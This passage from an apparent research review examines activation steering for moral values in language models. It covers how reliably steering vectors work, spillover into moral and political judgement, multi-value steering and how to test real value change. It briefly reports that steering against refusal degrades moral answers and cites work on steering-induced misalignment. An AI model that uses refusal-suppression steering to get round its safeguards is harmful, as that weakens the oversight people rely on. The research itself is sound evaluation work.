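A steering vector's average effect can hide many failures. If a vector has an effect of +2 on 70% of prompts and −1, opposite to the intended one, on the other 30%, its average effect is still +1.1. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which the same vector worked on some inputs and failed, weakened or reversed on others.

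*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for ways to predict how reliably steering works in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the resulting vector. Researchers could easily report both measures for moral vectors. The paper also found that seven styles of training prompt gave vectors with different directions but similar effectiveness, so vectors with the same effect may represent a concept differently.

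Strong steering can make a model's replies less coherent or less varied. When Tang and colleagues subtracted the hallucination vector from the original Llama model at full strength, the coherence of its replies fell to 40%. As Andersen and Dichas raised the steering strength in one Norwegian model, its answers narrowed from four distinct values to one.

The broadest measurements of spillover come from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, who applied five steering methods to three models. They steered against refusal, hallucination and bias, and measured the change $\Delta_i$ in each of the $n$ tests that the steering wasn't aimed at:

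$$\text{spillover} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i^2}$$

Squaring keeps improvements and losses from cancelling out. Average spillover was below 2% for reasoning and highest for social behaviour, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgement. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on commonsense moral questions by up to 26%, though the effect was negligible in Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. A developer who checks only reasoning after steering would therefore miss these changes in moral and political judgement.

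Applying the vector only to prompts that resemble the intended target reduced spillover but didn't eliminate it. Siu and colleagues didn't steer along moral directions, so their results don't measure how much spillover a care or fairness vector would cause.

### Steering for several values at once

In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied workplace scenarios that each involve several of 21 organisational values, such as confidentiality and innovation. They built a vector for each value by contrasting replies that followed all the relevant values with replies that broke them. The vectors for different values had cosines of 0.91 to 0.94. At a cosine of 0.92, steering one unit along one value's vector also moves the model 0.92 units along the other's, and removing this overlap from a vector leaves 39% of its length. Much of the overlap comes from the method, because the same pairs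 of replies often served for several values.

They then built more specific pairs by having the model answer each scenario twice, once with all the relevant values in its prompt and once with one value left out. They kept a pair only if the second reply no longer complied with the omitted value and both replies still satisfied at least half of the others. The cosines fell to between 0.09 and 0.45 in absolute value. Some of this drop may be noise, because the selection left an average of only 18 pairs per value for Qwen and 38 for Mistral.

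The lower overlap didn't bring independent control. Steering with only the values relevant to a scenario worked no better than adding one average vector to every scenario. With that average vector, the models complied with every relevant value in the following share of scenarios:

| Model | Neither | Prompt listing the values | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 67.4% | 62.4% | 69.6% |
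| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.6% | 60.5% | 66.2% | 72.6% |

Prompting worked better than steering in two of the three models, and combining the two worked best in all three. Another language model judged compliance, and two human annotators agreed only weakly on a sample, so differences of two or three points deserve little weight.

Prompting may have an advantage over steering because a prompt affects each token differently, while a steering vector usually changes the activations at every token in the same way. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained a steering method to vary its strength by token, imitating how prompts affect the model. The method outperformed existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on some tasks, but prompting was still better for complex instructions.

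Traits can also interfere with one another. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined persona vectors in pairs and found that they disrupted each other only when both traits were easy to steer. Traits that a model showed by default stayed stable. The paper argues against assuming that steering can adjust each trait independently.

### Whether a changed score is a changed value

Most of these studies measure ratings, labels or short continuations. Yu and colleagues shifted questionnaire scores in nearly all of their 14 models, but Xu and colleagues' steering changed which letter a model chose without making its ethical answers more accurate. Cho and colleagues improved price ratings by flipping a moral direction, so moral steering can also change ratings unrelated to morality.

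A questionnaire may not measure anything stable in a model. When the answer scale was reversed, Qwen3-8B had about a 30% chance of passing Andersen and Dichas's attention check, and the Norwegian persona raised that to about 98%. Comparing its moral scores before and after adding the persona would therefore partly compare answers from a model that usually fails the check with answers from one that nearly always passes.

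A value should affect how a model trades one thing off against another. Imagine a model that manages a hospital's rota through scheduling software. A nurse with a sick child asks to skip the weekend shift, and excusing the nurse means extra shifts for colleagues who have already done their share. If $C$ is the hardship avoided and $F$ is the unfairness to colleagues, we could model the choice as

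$$p(\text{excuse the nurse}) = \sigma(b + w_C\,C - w_F\,F)$$

Raising $b$ makes the model grant more requests of every kind, while raising $w_C$ makes it give more weight to hardship. Suppose $b$ starts at 0 and both weights at 1. With $C = F = 2$, the probability of granting the request is 50%. Raising $b$ to 1 increases it to 73%, and raising $w_C$ to 2 instead increases it to 88%. Only the change to $w_C$ looks like a stronger concern for care, because with no hardship and no unfairness at stake, it leaves the probability at 50%, while the change to $b$ still raises it to 73%.

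Researchers would need many such cases, with hardship and unfairness varied separately, to estimate these weights. A care vector should raise $w_C$, and a fairness vector should raise $w_F$. If both vectors mainly raise $b$, they make the model more agreeable. Abootorabi and colleagues make the related point that tests of a single value can't distinguish a meaningful vector from one that exploits a shortcut. Researchers should also record what the model enters in the rota, because it may express sympathy for the nurse but leave the shift unchanged.

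The effect would also have to persist. The steered model should make similar trade-offs late in a long task, in another language, and after a manager tells it to ignore personal circumstances. When Tlaie repeatedly gave eight unsteered models the same dilemmas, the ethical school of their answers was less than 60% consistent, so a test needs enough repetitions to distinguish steering from ordinary variation. The same test should be run with random vectors of the same length, and with a prompt asking for more compassion.

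A vector added while the model runs stops working as soon as the operator removes it. Preventive steering adds the vector only during training and removes it before anyone uses the model, so the effect has to last without it. To test this, researchers could fine-tune the model again on harmless data and check whether its choices in the rota stay the same.
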